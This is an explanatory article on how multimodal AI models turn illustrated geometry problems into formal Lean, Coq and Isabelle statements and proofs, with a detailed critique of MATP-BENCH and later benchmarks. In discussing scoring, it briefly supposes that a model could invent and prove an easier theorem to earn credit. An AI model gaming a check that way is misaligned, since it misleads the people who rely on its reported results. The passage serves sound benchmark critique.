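# Turning geometry and high-school mathematics problems into formal statements and proofs with multimodal AI models

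## What are a formal statement and a formal proof?

Formal mathematics is written in a language so exact that a computer can check each step of an argument. People usually write it with a proof assistant, a program in which a person or an AI model defines mathematical objects, states theorems about them and writes proofs for the program to check. Very little mathematics starts out in this form. Textbooks and competitions pose problems in ordinary prose, and geometry problems often leave part of the information to a diagram. A person or model must therefore rewrite a problem in the proof assistant's language before the program can check a solution.

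When a program does the rewriting, researchers call it autoformalization. Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, can attempt it on illustrated problems. In an early attempt, *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry*, Murphy, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave problems from Euclid's *Elements* and their diagrams to GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images.

A machine-checked solution has two parts. The formal statement is the theorem, including its objects, hypotheses and conclusion. The formal proof is a derivation of that theorem that the proof assistant accepts. In the main tests of 2025, multimodal models wrote acceptable statements far more often than proofs.

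Mathematicians are interested in formal proofs largely because of a problem of trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a bottleneck in which no researcher can personally check every result the field produces, and says that a proof assistant reduces repeated checking by hand.

### The parts of a proof assistant

The kernel of a proof assistant is the small program that accepts or rejects proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book on the internals of the proof assistant Lean, defines the kernel as a program with only what is needed to build expressions in Lean's logical language and check them. The kernel is deliberately small because everyone who relies on a formal proof relies on it, and other programmers can inspect a small program or write their own version and compare results.

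In Lean, a statement is a type, roughly in the programmer's sense, and a proof is a term of that type, a long expression that records every inference. The kernel checks that the term really has the type. Hardly anyone writes such terms by hand for a serious theorem, so users write tactics instead. These are commands that each carry out one step or many automatic steps, such as replacing a symbol by its definition or running an algebra routine on an equation. Each tactic produces a piece of the term, and the kernel checks the result. According to the Lean reference manual, a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the system. The same applies when a language model writes the tactics. Nobody needs to trust the model's reasoning, because a bad step produces an error message and no theorem.

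Many AI provers work in a loop with a proof assistant. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, describes how the proof assistant displays the current goals and available facts, the model proposes a tactic, and the proof assistant runs it and returns either new goals or an error.

Each proof assistant comes with a library of definitions and proved theorems, so users don't have to define basic objects such as the real numbers themselves. Volunteers maintain Lean's main library, Mathlib, which is growing quickly. It had 124,201 definitions in early February 2026, according to Commelin (2026) in *O(1000) definitions for Annals*, a thread on the Lean users' chat. An older count on the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page gives 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems from 588 contributors.

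Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`. Lean compiles a file that contains it but issues a warning. Internally, `sorry` becomes an axiom named `sorryAx`, in effect an assumption that the missing proof exists. Ending a theorem with `sorry` is a convenient way to write a formal statement without its proof. But it can mislead careless testers because, according to the Lean manual, the editor shows blue double check marks beside a proved theorem even if an earlier theorem it depends on still contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes the gap, since a complete proof should use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

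### Lean 4, Coq and Isabelle/HOL

Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, aiming to combine a small, independently implementable kernel with strong automation. Most recent AI work on formal proof uses Lean 4, the current major version.

Coq is older than Lean. Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet began it in 1984 at the INRIA research centre in Rocquencourt, France, according to the project's own history. Like Lean, it is based on a dependent type theory, a logic in which statements are types, and it has a small kernel and a tactic language. The developers renamed it the Rocq Prover, starting with version 9.0, but many AI papers still use the old name.

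Isabelle comes from the University of Cambridge and the Technical University of Munich. It is a generic framework that supports several logics, and Isabelle/HOL, the version for higher-order logic, is by far the most widely used. Its users write proofs in a structured language called Isar, which reads more like a textbook argument than a list of tactics does. Its best-known automated tool, Sledgehammer, calls external automatic provers to help prove a goal.

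### An isosceles triangle, stated and proved

Take a standard school exercise. In triangle ABC the sides AB and AC are equal, and M is the midpoint of BC. Show that AM is perpendicular to BC. In Lean 4 with Mathlib, the statement can look like this:

```lean
theorem isosceles_median
    (A B C M : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2))
    (hAB : dist A B = dist A C)
    (hM : M = midpoint ℝ B C) :
    inner ℝ (A -ᵥ M) (C -ᵥ B) = 0 := by
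  sorry
```

The first line gives the theorem a name. The second introduces four points of the real plane. `EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2)` is the space of pairs of real numbers with the ordinary distance, and `Fin 2` is a set of two labels, one for each coordinate. The third line is the hypothesis AB = AC, labeled `hAB` so that the proof can refer to it. The fourth states that M is the midpoint of BC, where `ℝ` is the kind of number used for halving. The colon at the end of that line separates the hypotheses from the conclusion.

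The conclusion on the fifth line expresses "perpendicular" as an equation. `A -ᵥ M` is the vector from M to A, `C -ᵥ B` is the vector from B to C, and `inner` is their dot product, which is zero exactly when the vectors are at right angles or one of them is zero. The proof goes after `:= by`, where `sorry` is a placeholder. Many geometry statements need a hypothesis that rules out triangles whose vertices all lie on one line, but this one doesn't because the theorem holds for those triangles too.

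A formal statement needs the right spelling as well as the right mathematics. In an older copy of Mathlib's *Perpendicular bisector of a segment* page, `inner` is followed directly by the two vectors, while in a newer copy of Mathlib's *Properties of inner product spaces* page, the number system comes between `inner` and the vectors, as above. A model that learned the older form can write a statement that has the right meaning but fails with the current library.

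Nothing so far requires any notion of why the theorem is true. For the proof, start from A and write u = B − A and v = C − A. The midpoint then satisfies M − A = (u + v)/2, and the side BC is C − B = v − u. Multiply:

(u + v)/2 · (v − u) = (u·v − u·u + v·v − v·u)/2 = (|v|² − |u|²)/2 = 0

The mixed terms cancel, and the last step holds because |u| is the length AB and |v| is the length AC. (The Lean statement has A − M where the calculation has M − A. This changes only the sign, and zero has none.)

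For example, if A = (0, 3), B = (−2, 0) and C = (2, 0), the two vectors are u = (−2, −3) and v = (2, −3), both of squared length 13. M is the origin, so M − A = (0, −3), C − B = (4, 0), and their dot product is 0. If C moves to (3, 0), the squared lengths become 13 and 18, and the dot product becomes (18 − 13)/2 = 2.5. The dot product is zero only when AB = AC, so the proof needs that hypothesis.

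The idea behind the proof is to measure everything from A and notice that a sum times a difference gives a difference of squares. A schoolbook proof would instead use the fact that triangles ABM and ACM have matching sides of equal length, and so have equal angles at M. Neither idea appears in the formal statement, and translating the problem correctly does not help a prover find one.

In this case a prover can also look the answer up. Mathlib already contains a theorem that a point lies on the perpendicular bisector of a segment if and only if it is equally far from both ends, and another that it lies there if and only if the dot product in our conclusion is zero. Chained together, they replace the `sorry`:

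```lean
  rw [hM]
  exact AffineSubspace.mem_perpBisector_iff_inner_eq_zero.mp
    (AffineSubspace.mem_perpBisector_iff_dist_eq.mpr hAB)
```

The first tactic, `rw`, replaces M by the midpoint of B and C. The second, read from the inside out, uses `hAB` to show that A is on the perpendicular bisector, and then uses that to show that the dot product is zero. The suffixes `.mpr` and `.mp` apply an "if and only if" from right to left and from left to right, respectively. The formal proof is shorter than the argument by hand, but writing it requires knowing that these theorems exist and how they fit together. The library rarely contains the answer to an olympiad problem, so a prover usually has to build the argument itself, often after adding a point, line or circle that the problem never mentions (an auxiliary construction).

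### Three tasks

The example contains three tasks for a model, and test results make sense only if we keep them apart. *MATP-BENCH* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives them a compact notation. It is a test set of 1,056 illustrated theorems with manually written statements in Lean 4, Coq and Isabelle. In its notation, I is the image, S the problem in ordinary words, T the formal statement and P the formal proof. Check(T, P) = True means that the proof assistant accepts P as a proof of T.

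| Task | Input | Output | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement formalization | I and S | T | T expresses the same claim as I and S together |
| Proof construction | T | P | Check(T, P) = True |
| End-to-end task | I and S | the pair (T, P) | Check(T, P) = True, for a T that expresses the original claim |

In the triangle example, statement formalization produces the lines up to and including `sorry`. Proof construction starts from those lines and must replace `sorry` with a proof. The end-to-end task starts from the drawing and the sentence and must produce the whole file. The drawing can be essential. A textbook might print only "show that AM is perpendicular to BC" and mark the equal sides with ticks in the figure, so a model that ignores the figure cannot arrive at `hAB`. For this reason, He and colleagues do not give models the finished T in the end-to-end task.

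Their formula for the end-to-end task contains only the condition Check(T, P) = True. It omits the table's requirement that T express the original claim, which they handle by also testing statement formalization alone. Without that requirement, a model could invent an easy theorem, prove it, and get credit.

### Compiling, faithfulness and pass@n

A statement compiles when the proof assistant accepts it as well formed, meaning that every name exists, every function receives the right kind of object, and the brackets match. Lean papers also say that such a statement "elaborates". A statement is faithful when it expresses the same claim as the original problem. Murphy and colleagues note that researchers had widely used the share of statements that compile as a proxy for the share that are faithful, and that this proxy is poor because a well-formed statement can make a different claim.

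Suppose a model translating the triangle problem writes `dist A B = dist B C` for the hypothesis, equating the wrong pair of sides. The statement compiles but is false. With B = (0, 0), A = (2, 0) and C = (0, 2), both lengths are 2, M is (0, 1), and the dot product of A − M = (2, −1) with C − B = (0, 2) is −2, not 0. No prover can prove the statement, so a test that records only finished proofs will count the translator's mistake as the prover's failure.

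Suppose instead that the hypotheses are right but the conclusion is `dist M B = dist M C`. This statement also compiles, and it is true because M is the midpoint. The kernel accepts its easy proof, which doesn't need the right angle. This mistake is the more dangerous of the two because the accepted proof makes the formalization look correct.

The kernel cannot detect an unfaithful formal statement. It compares two formal objects, T and P, whereas faithfulness is a relation between T and a sentence with a picture, which have no formal meaning to compare against. According to the Lean manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". The manual's strictest procedure, meant for proofs from a possibly dishonest source, uses a tool called `comparator`. Someone trustworthy writes a "challenge" file of theorems with `sorry` in place of proofs,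 and the prover returns a file with the proofs filled in. The tool then confirms that the statements match exactly, that the proofs use no unapproved axioms and, in its strictest mode, that several independently written kernels accept the proofs. The manual still lists human error in the challenge file's statements among the remaining risks.

Nothing comparable to the kernel checks whether a formal statement matches the original problem. Instead, a mathematician can read the formal text, a program can compare it with a reference statement that a person wrote, or another AI model can judge it. He et al. used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide whether a model's statement agreed with their handwritten one. All of these methods can make mistakes, whereas the kernel practically never does when it checks a proof.

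Models are scored by pass@n, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of n attempts. He and colleagues report it mainly for n = 10. The number of attempts makes a large difference. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

Pass@10 counts a success if any of ten attempts is judged correct. For proof construction this is harmless, apart from the extra computation, because the kernel rejects the failed proofs and the user keeps one that works. With statement formalization, a model that writes one faithful statement in ten leaves the user with ten candidates that may all compile and no mechanical way to pick the right one. A judge that sometimes accepts wrong statements is also more likely to accept at least one when it checks ten. Pass@10 therefore overstates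 what a user would get from a model's statements, but not from its proofs of a given statement.

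## How large was the gap between stating and proving in 2025?

The claim that models could state problems much better than they could prove them rests mainly on MATP-BENCH, which He and colleagues released in June 2025. In their Lean tests, six multimodal models wrote an acceptable statement for 45.16% of the problems on average, and a statement with a working proof for 4.26%. The second figure is clearly low, but it is less clear how much of the gap comes from proving, because the scores differ in other ways too.

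### The problems and the two tasks

Of the 1,056 problems, 472 are at high-school level, 468 at university level and 116 at competition level. The high-school and university problems come from public collections of illustrated mathematics problems, and the competition problems come from olympiad papers. Most of the problems are in plane, solid or analytic geometry.

The level labels are a rough guide to difficulty. One sample high-school problem is to find the area of a triangle drawn across two adjacent squares of different sizes. A sample university problem is to count the paths along the edges of a regular icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces, from the top corner to the bottom one, moving only down or sideways and never visiting a corner twice. This takes careful counting but no university mathematics. The text gives the answer, 810, because a formal theorem has to contain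 a definite claim, so the model has to prove the answer but not find it.

He and his colleagues had to write all 3,168 formal statements by hand because the text of many problems is incomplete. Someone had to find the facts given only in the figures and add them as hypotheses.

Three of the six models tested were reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer: OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The other three were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two models with downloadable weights, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision.

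Task 1 of MATP-BENCH is the end-to-end task, and Task 2 is statement formalization alone. Neither task gives the model a correct formal statement to prove, although the reference statements would have made such a test easy to set up. The benchmark therefore does not measure proof construction directly, and readers have to infer it by comparing the two scores.

### Scores in Lean

The table gives pass@10 scores for the six-model average and the three models that did best overall.

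| Lean 4, pass@10 (%) | High school | University | Competition | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Statement and proof (Task 1)** | | | | |
| Six-model average | 6.39 | 2.85 | 1.29 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.32 | 2.99 | 3.45 | 5.87 |
| o1 | 7.63 | 4.70 | 1.72 | 5.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.20 | 3.85 | 1.72 | 5.11 |
| **Statement only (Task 2)** | | | | |
| Six-model average | 40.36 | 48.52 | 51.27 | 45.16 |
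| GPT-4.1 | 47.58 | 58.19 | 56.03 | 53.20 |
| o1 | 53.12 | 61.28 | 63.32 | 58.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.07 | 60.42 | 61.64 | 57.26 |

GPT-4.1 solved 62 of the 1,056 problems end to end, o1 solved 60, Claude 54, Gemini 51, Llama 26 and Qwen 17. GPT-4.1 was two problems ahead of o1 in the scores from He and colleagues, although they describe o1 as the strongest model here, so long reasoning before the answer brought no visible advantage in Lean. Without Llama and Qwen, the averages are about 55% for statements and 5.4% end to end, so the gap is still about ten to one. The end-to-end average was higher in Coq than in Lean, at 12.15%, and about the same in Isabelle, at 4.65%.

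On harder problems, the models scored higher on formal statements but succeeded less often end to end. The average score for statements alone rose from about 40% on high-school problems to 51% on competition problems. End to end, the six models together had 181 successes on high-school problems, 80 on university problems and 9 on competition problems, and the success rate fell fivefold from high-school to competition problems. Nine successes are too few to rank the models on competition problems, but the overall decline is far too steep to be chance.

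Olympiad problems were easier to translate than school exercises, and He and colleagues conjecture that this is because competition texts are often more complete and precise. They offer this explanation for their Coq results, where the rise from school to olympiad problems is steeper. It is plausible, because an olympiad problem has to be unambiguous to contestants from many countries and its figure usually illustrates what the words already say, whereas a school exercise may give a length or a right angle only in the drawing. They attribute the low proof scores on the same problems to the elaborate steps that olympiad proofs require, such as adding auxiliary lines.

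Dividing one score by the other gives a rough estimate of how often a model that could state a problem could also prove it. The estimate is about one in six for high-school problems, one in seventeen for university problems and one in forty for competition problems. These fractions assume that every proof the proof assistant accepted proved the right theorem, which is doubtful for reasons given below.

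### What more attempts add

Both scores depend on the number of attempts, as this table of six-model averages in Lean shows.

| Attempts allowed | Statement and proof (%) | Statement only (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.52 | 28.4 |
| 5 | 2.46 | about 42 |
| 10 | 4.26 | 45.2 |

The first two figures in the last column are recalculated because the published averages, 30.52% and 48.17%, do not match the individual models' scores. The second must be wrong because it is higher than the average for ten attempts, and a model cannot solve fewer problems with more attempts. The error comes from Llama's overall score at five attempts, which is published as 55.17% although the model scored between 13.58% and 25.90% at every level.

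A model's first attempt at a formal statement was acceptable more than a quarter of the time, and attempts after the fifth added little. Ten attempts nearly tripled the end-to-end score, from 1.52% to 4.26%, so the ratio between the tasks shrank from about 19:1 to about 11:1. If every problem had had the same 1.52% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts would have solved about 14% of them. Instead, the successes clustered on a few problems that the models could solve repeatedly, and most of the others were out of reach.

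The end-to-end scores also rose faster in later attempts. Summed over the six models, the second to fifth attempts added 60 solved problems, or 15 per attempt, while the sixth to tenth added 114, or about 23 per attempt. If the attempts were all alike, later ones should add fewer new solutions, because the easy problems are solved first. Chance may explain part of the difference, or the attempts may not all have been made under the same conditions. The end-to-end score was still rising at the last attempt, so 4.26% partly reflects the number of attempts allowed.

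### What the two scores really compare

Some gap between stating and proving is expected, because a system that proves the right theorem has also stated it. An accurate end-to-end score therefore cannot exceed an accurate statement score. Explaining why the gap was so large requires knowing what each score counts.

Task 1 counts accepted proofs, and He and colleagues rely on Task 2 to guard against invented theorems. But the statements in Task 2 come from separate answers to a different prompt. A good Task 2 score shows that a model can formalize problems faithfully, but not whether the theorems it proved in Task 1 match the problems. Some of the 62 theorems that GPT-4.1 proved may therefore not match their problems. This flaw can only inflate the end-to-end score, so correcting it would widen the gap.

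Task 2 has the opposite weakness, because if GPT-4o was a lenient judge, the statement score is too high and the gap too wide. But leniency alone could explain the whole gap only if GPT-4o was wrong about more than nine in ten of the problems it passed.

A third difference is that in Task 2, GPT-4o judges the meaning of the statement, which does not have to compile. An end-to-end answer in Task 1 must compile in full. A model that had the right idea but used an outdated name for a Mathlib function could therefore pass Task 2 and fail Task 1.

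More recent work suggests that this happens often. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *MechGeo* that end-to-end accuracy mixes three kinds of failure, which they score separately: the statement may not compile, it may compile but misrepresent the problem, or the proof may fail. In one experiment, seven models from 2026 translated 200 geometry problems directly from text into Lean, and only 513 of the 1,400 statements (36.6%) compiled. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 110 of 200 compiled, and for Claude Opus 4.8, 98 did. The models of early 2025 are unlikely to have done better in a single attempt. Ten attempts would have helped them, but a good part of the gap in MATP-BENCH may still consist of statements that a reader would accept but that do not compile in Lean.

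Compilation errors alone probably don't explain the failures, and the best evidence is the pattern by difficulty. In the direct translations that Shen and colleagues collected, 71 of 154 statements of classical theorems compiled (46%), against 91 of 301 statements of International Mathematical Olympiad problems (30%). Harder problems do make for more fragile Lean code, but the difference is only a factor of one and a half. In MATP-BENCH, end-to-end success fell by a factor of five between high-school and competition problems, while GPT-4o's approval of the statements rose. Difficulty with the proofs is the most likely reason for the rest of the decline. The comparison is loose because the models and problems differ, but it supports the conclusion of He and colleagues that proof construction was the main bottleneck, at least for the harder problems. For the high-school problems, where a proof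 may take only a few steps, errors in names, imports and syntax may account for more of the failures in their data.

### Answering in one shot

The models also had to write the statement and proof in one go, without the error messages that users of a proof assistant normally rely on. Each of the ten attempts started from scratch, so a model that misspelled one lemma in an otherwise good proof could not correct it. He and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest interactive proving as future work.

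*IndiMathBench* (2025), a test set of 312 theorems already stated in Lean, gives an idea of how much the handicap matters. Because the models receive the formal statement, it also isolates the task of proving it, which MATP-BENCH leaves out. In a single turn, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and o3 each proved the same single theorem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro proved none. With compiler feedback and up to ten turns, Claude Sonnet 4 proved 4, Gemini 12 and GPT-5 36.

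Single-turn scores were near zero even when models were given the correct statement, which confirms that writing a whole formal proof without feedback was very hard in 2025 and that bad translation was not the only cause of the low scores in MATP-BENCH. But one model went from proving 1 theorem to proving 36 when it could read error messages, so the single-turn test greatly understated its ability. Feedback still might not have helped with the geometry problems in MATP-BENCH, since none of the models in *IndiMathBench* solved a geometry problem with or without it.

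### Errors in the published figures

MATP-BENCH reports different averages in its text and its tables. The average end-to-end score in Lean is 4.68% in the text and 4.26% in the tables. By level, the averages are 6.96%, 3.12% and 2.08% in the text and 6.39%, 2.85% and 1.29% in the tables. For statements alone, the average is 46.81% in the text and 45.16% in the table. The tables' averages for ten attempts match the individual models' Lean scores, so they are better to use.

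A few entries cannot be correct. An overall score is a weighted average of the scores at the three levels, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. For statements in Coq, o1 scores 42.65%, 45.64% and 63.37% at the three levels but 41.31% overall, which is below all three. Weighting the levels by their numbers of problems would give about 46%. The model's overall score is also higher with five attempts (44.85%) than with ten.

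The Lean statement scores don't all convert to whole numbers of problems. For example, o1's 53.12% of 472 high-school problems is 250.7, so either the denominator was different or the scores were averaged further. The end-to-end Lean scores convert almost exactly to whole numbers of problems, and the counts at the three levels add up to the overall scores. The low end-to-end figure in the comparison is therefore more reliable than the high statement figure, which is best read as "roughly half for the better models".

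The captions of the published prompts also appear to be swapped. The prompt labeled for proving tells the model to write only the theorem, end it with `sorry` and not attempt a proof. The prompt labeled for formalization asks for a complete formal proof. The mistake is probably in the captions, not in the experiment. If the models had received the first prompt in Task 1, they should have scored close to zero, unless the checker accepted files containing `sorry`. In that case, the end-to-end score would have measured little more than whether a statement compiled.

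### No later run

These doubts would matter little if someone had repeated the test with better models and cleaner scoring, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a run of MATP-BENCH with any model from late 2025 or 2026. An October 2025 copy of the project's page still listed only the original six models.

*Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the benchmark as evidence that formally verified multimodal mathematics "remains a grand challenge" for frontier models, but does not run it. Its experiments use Geometry3K and PGPS9K, two sets of illustrated problems that ask for an answer rather than a proof in Lean, Coq or Isabelle. When the paper appeared in June 2026, the benchmark results it cited were a year old and the models tested were several generations out of date.

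The closest later tests use other problems. *MMFormalizer* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on turning images and text into Lean, using PhyX-AF, a test set drawn largely from physics. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most accurate, and geometry was generally the hardest domain for the models. Shen and colleagues cover both statements and proofs with models from mid-2026, but their 200 problems are text without diagrams. A current model's score on the original 1,056 problems, pictures included, is unknown.

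## What can models take from the diagram?

To formalize an illustrated problem, a model has to include the information the figure adds and leave out incidental features of the drawing. MATP-BENCH does not score this step separately, but several other tests do, at least in part.

### Facts that only the figure supplies

Suppose a textbook problem reads, "Points A, B and C lie on a line, AB = 5 and BC = 3. Find AC." The text allows two answers, 8 if the figure shows B between A and C, and 2 if it shows C between A and B. A Lean statement that concludes `dist A C = 8` therefore needs the hypothesis `Sbtw ℝ A B C`, Mathlib's notation for B lying strictly between A and C. Without it the statement is false, because A = 0, B = 5 and C = 2 on the number line satisfy the other conditions but give AC = 2.

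Besides the order of points along a line, a drawing gives readers the labels, including those of points that the text never mentions, and incidence, meaning which points lie on which lines and circles. It also shows which side of a line a point is on. If two equilateral triangles ABC and ABD share the side AB, then C and D coincide when they are on the same side of AB and are √3 · AB apart when they are on opposite sides. Tick marks show equal lengths, small squares in corners show right angles, and printed numbers give measurements.

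School problems depend on such facts very often. Li and colleagues compared the points in the text with the points in the figure for the 601 test problems of Geometry3K. The two sets matched in only 142 problems. The figure had additional points in 262, and the labels failed to match in some other way in the remaining 197.

But a drawing shows a single instance, and some of its features are accidental. For example, a theorem may be about the foot D of the altitude from A in any triangle ABC. Most people would draw an acute triangle, in which D falls between B and C, but if the angle at B is obtuse, D falls outside that segment. A model that copies the order of the points from the picture adds a hypothesis, so its theorem covers fewer triangles. In the problem about AC, however, the model had to copy exactly this kind of fact. To tell the two cases apart, it has to understand what the problem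 is about.

Euclid took facts from his figures and sometimes left out cases they didn't show. To build an equilateral triangle on a segment, he draws a circle centered at each end and passing through the other, then uses a point where the circles cross. He never proves that they cross, because the reader can see it in the figure. Murphy and colleagues found that he often proved only one case of a theorem that has several. Most of these omissions are harmless, but in Proposition 24 of the first book he proved a simple case and left out a harder one.

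Dai, Cabral and colleagues (2026), in *From Symbolic Perception to Logical Deduction*, warn that printed diagrams are often rough sketches. Their program therefore compares what it reads in the diagram with the text. If the text calls ABCD a rectangle, the program records parallel and perpendicular sides, whatever the angles in the sketch look like. It cannot check facts this way if they appear only in the diagram.

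### How accurately models read figures

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geoparsing*, measured diagram reading on its own. They collected about 29,000 diagrams and paired each with a formal description that lists its points, lines, circles and relations, such as a right angle or a given length. Descriptions of solid figures also list planes and solids. They scored each model's list against the correct one, penalizing both false and missing items.

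On plane figures, InternVL3.5-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, scored 95.6 out of 100 for points but 60.2 for lines. Another small model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-7B, scored 94.3 for points and between 52 and 58 for lines, circles and relations. Both models could find the labeled points but could not reliably identify what connected them. The study's own parser, trained for the task, averaged 96.4 on plane figures and 94.9 on solid ones, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, though the test figures came from the same collection as its training data.

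Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gained 10.1 percentage points on Geometry3K when the parser's description was added to its input. It gained only 3.1 points on a test of solid geometry, so misread figures were probably not its main difficulty there.

An earlier experiment on Lean statements found a much smaller effect. In January 2024, Murphy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the text of 143 problems and gave GPT-4V the text and the diagram, with five worked examples each. GPT-4 formalized 18.9% of the statements correctly and GPT-4V 21.0%, a difference of three problems. On 100 schoolbook problems, GPT-4 proved 25% and GPT-4V 31%, and five of the six additional proofs were about triangles.

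This comparison provides little evidence about the value of diagrams. Murphy and colleagues had filled in missing details in the text of the schoolbook problems by hand, so the text already contained most of what GPT-4V could have learned from the diagrams.

### From the picture to Lean

MMFormalizer, which Xiong and colleagues released in January 2026, builds Lean statements from images piece by piece. One of their examples is a regular hexagonal prism.

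1. A multimodal model breaks the image into points, lines and regions and notes how they are related, for example that two are adjacent or parallel, or that one contains another. It gives each part a short description in words.
2. Each description becomes a query to LeanSearch, a search engine for Lean libraries, which here covers Mathlib and the physics library PhysLean. The engine returns the closest definitions and theorems, and the model picks the best match. The model keeps splitting complicated parts into simpler ones until it reaches an axiom or a basic quantity, which in geometry is usually length. In one run without an explicit stopping rule, it went through 684 splits and failed.
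3. The model then works back up. It defines an edge from two vertices, a face from its edges and the prism from its faces, and adds the condition that the edges of the base are equal. The Lean compiler checks each new piece.
4. A model acting as judge receives the image, the text and each formal statement, and accepts or rejects it. The result counts only if the judge accepts every statement in the chain.

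This procedure has clear advantages over the one-shot answers in MATP-BENCH because the model looks up library names instead of recalling them, and because a compilation error shows up in the piece that caused it.

The accompanying test set, PhyX-AF, has 115 problems. Judging by the percentages in the results, 80 are in geometry, 10 are about graphs of functions and 25 are in physics. Of the geometry problems, 50 are exam problems, 20 were generated by a program and 10 are in analytic geometry. The table gives the share of statements that the judge accepted when the model worked from the image and from the text, and the share that people accepted. The last row is calculated from the others.

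| Geometry problems (number) | GPT-5, image | GPT-5, text | GPT-5, people | Gemini 3 Pro, image | Gemini 3 Pro, text | Gemini 3 Pro, people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam, plane (25) | 20 | 0 | 12 | 76 | 0 | 72 |
| Exam, solid (25) | 28 | 8 | 28 | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| Synthetic, plane (10) | 40 | 30 | 20 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Synthetic, solid (10) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| Analytic, plane (5) | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
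| Analytic, solid (5) | 20 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| All geometry (80) | 22.5 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 65.0 | 13.8 | 56.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro was almost five times as successful with the picture as without it, which shows that it could use a figure when it needed one. But the results don't show how much figures help on ordinary problems. Xiong and colleagues had removed every problem that a solver could handle from the text alone, so the text columns were bound to have low scores.

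In the text columns, the judge accepted all five of GPT-5's statements in analytic solid geometry, while human checkers accepted none. With only five problems in the group, each statement moves the score by 20 points. The judges were also unreliable: on GPT-5's synthetic geometry statements, five judge models agreed with people only 40% to 60% of the time. The human figures are the ones to use, and by that measure Gemini 3 Pro formalized 45 of the 80 geometry problems and GPT-5 formalized 14.

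Xiong and colleagues call geometry the most challenging domain. That is true of GPT-5, which did better in physics, where people accepted 11 of its 25 statements. Gemini 3 Pro did worse in physics than in geometry, with only 5 of its 25 physics statements accepted.

Most failures occurred at compilation, before people judged whether the statements had the right meaning. With the image, 53 of Gemini 3 Pro's geometry statements compiled, and people accepted 45 of them. For GPT-5, 21 compiled and 14 were accepted. Even with library search and access to a compiler, GPT-5 failed to produce valid Lean for about three quarters of the problems. Some of these failures may have started with a misread figure, but the scores do not distinguish those from coding errors.

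### From the picture to a geometry solver

Other researchers translate the problem into a small language made for geometry rather than into Lean. It has expressions such as `Parallel(Line(A,B),Line(C,D))` and `Equals(Angle(A,B,C),54)`. A program called a symbolic solver then applies geometry theorems from a stored list until it finds the quantity in question. The result is usually a number, not a proof that a proof assistant can check.

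Li and colleagues built such a system, SD-GPS, in June 2026. A 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL reads the diagram and the text together and writes the formal description. They trained it first on correct descriptions and then by trial and error, rewarding descriptions that the solver could read, that contained no contradictions, and that led to the right answer. When the solver gets stuck, the model may suggest an intermediate lemma, which the solver uses only if it can verify it.

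SD-GPS solved 86.4% of the Geometry3K problems when it was not given answer options, and 90.4% when it was. On PGPS9K, the larger set, it solved 79.8% and 84.5%. Accuracy fell as the figure had to supply more of the information. Before lemma suggestions were added, the system solved 94.3% of the problems whose text named every point, 84.3% of those with additional points in the figure, and 77.7% of the rest.

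Kimi K2.5, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered 82.9% of the Geometry3K problems correctly when asked directly, but only 28.5% when it had to write a description for the solver instead. Part of the direct score may be memory, since these problems have been public for years and Dai and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5 Pro had seen some problems from older test sets. Still, the drop is too large to blame on misreading the figures, so Kimi K2.5 could evidently use many figures that it could not describe in an unfamiliar formal language. After training, the far smaller Qwen model reached 79.5% when writing descriptions for the solver.

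A correct description can also lead a model to a wrong answer. In *GeoReform*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave formal descriptions of 200 Geometry3K problems to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which then solved the problems itself. With the descriptions, the model corrected 28 wrong answers but got 13 problems wrong that it had previously answered correctly. In one of these, it needed only the fact that the diagonals of a parallelogram bisect each other, but a list of angle relations misled it. In another, it could not tell which angle in the figure a label referred to.

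GeoReform improves the instructions for writing the descriptions. A model checks failed solutions for faults in the descriptions and rewrites the instructions. The program keeps the new version if it works better on a sample of problems. On multiple-choice questions, the smallest Qwen3-VL scored 33.5% with the picture and text alone, 42.0% with descriptions written to the initial instructions and 56.0% with the improved ones. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 76.5%, 82.0% and 88.0% in the same three conditions. GPT-5 wrote all the descriptions, so some of the smaller models' gain came from a stronger model's reading of the figure.

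The paper also includes a test with descriptions that human annotators had prepared for PGPS9K, which raised the largest model's score from 76.5% to 87.0%. This roughly indicates how much an accurate description helps a fairly strong model, though some of the gain may come from having the facts neatly listed.

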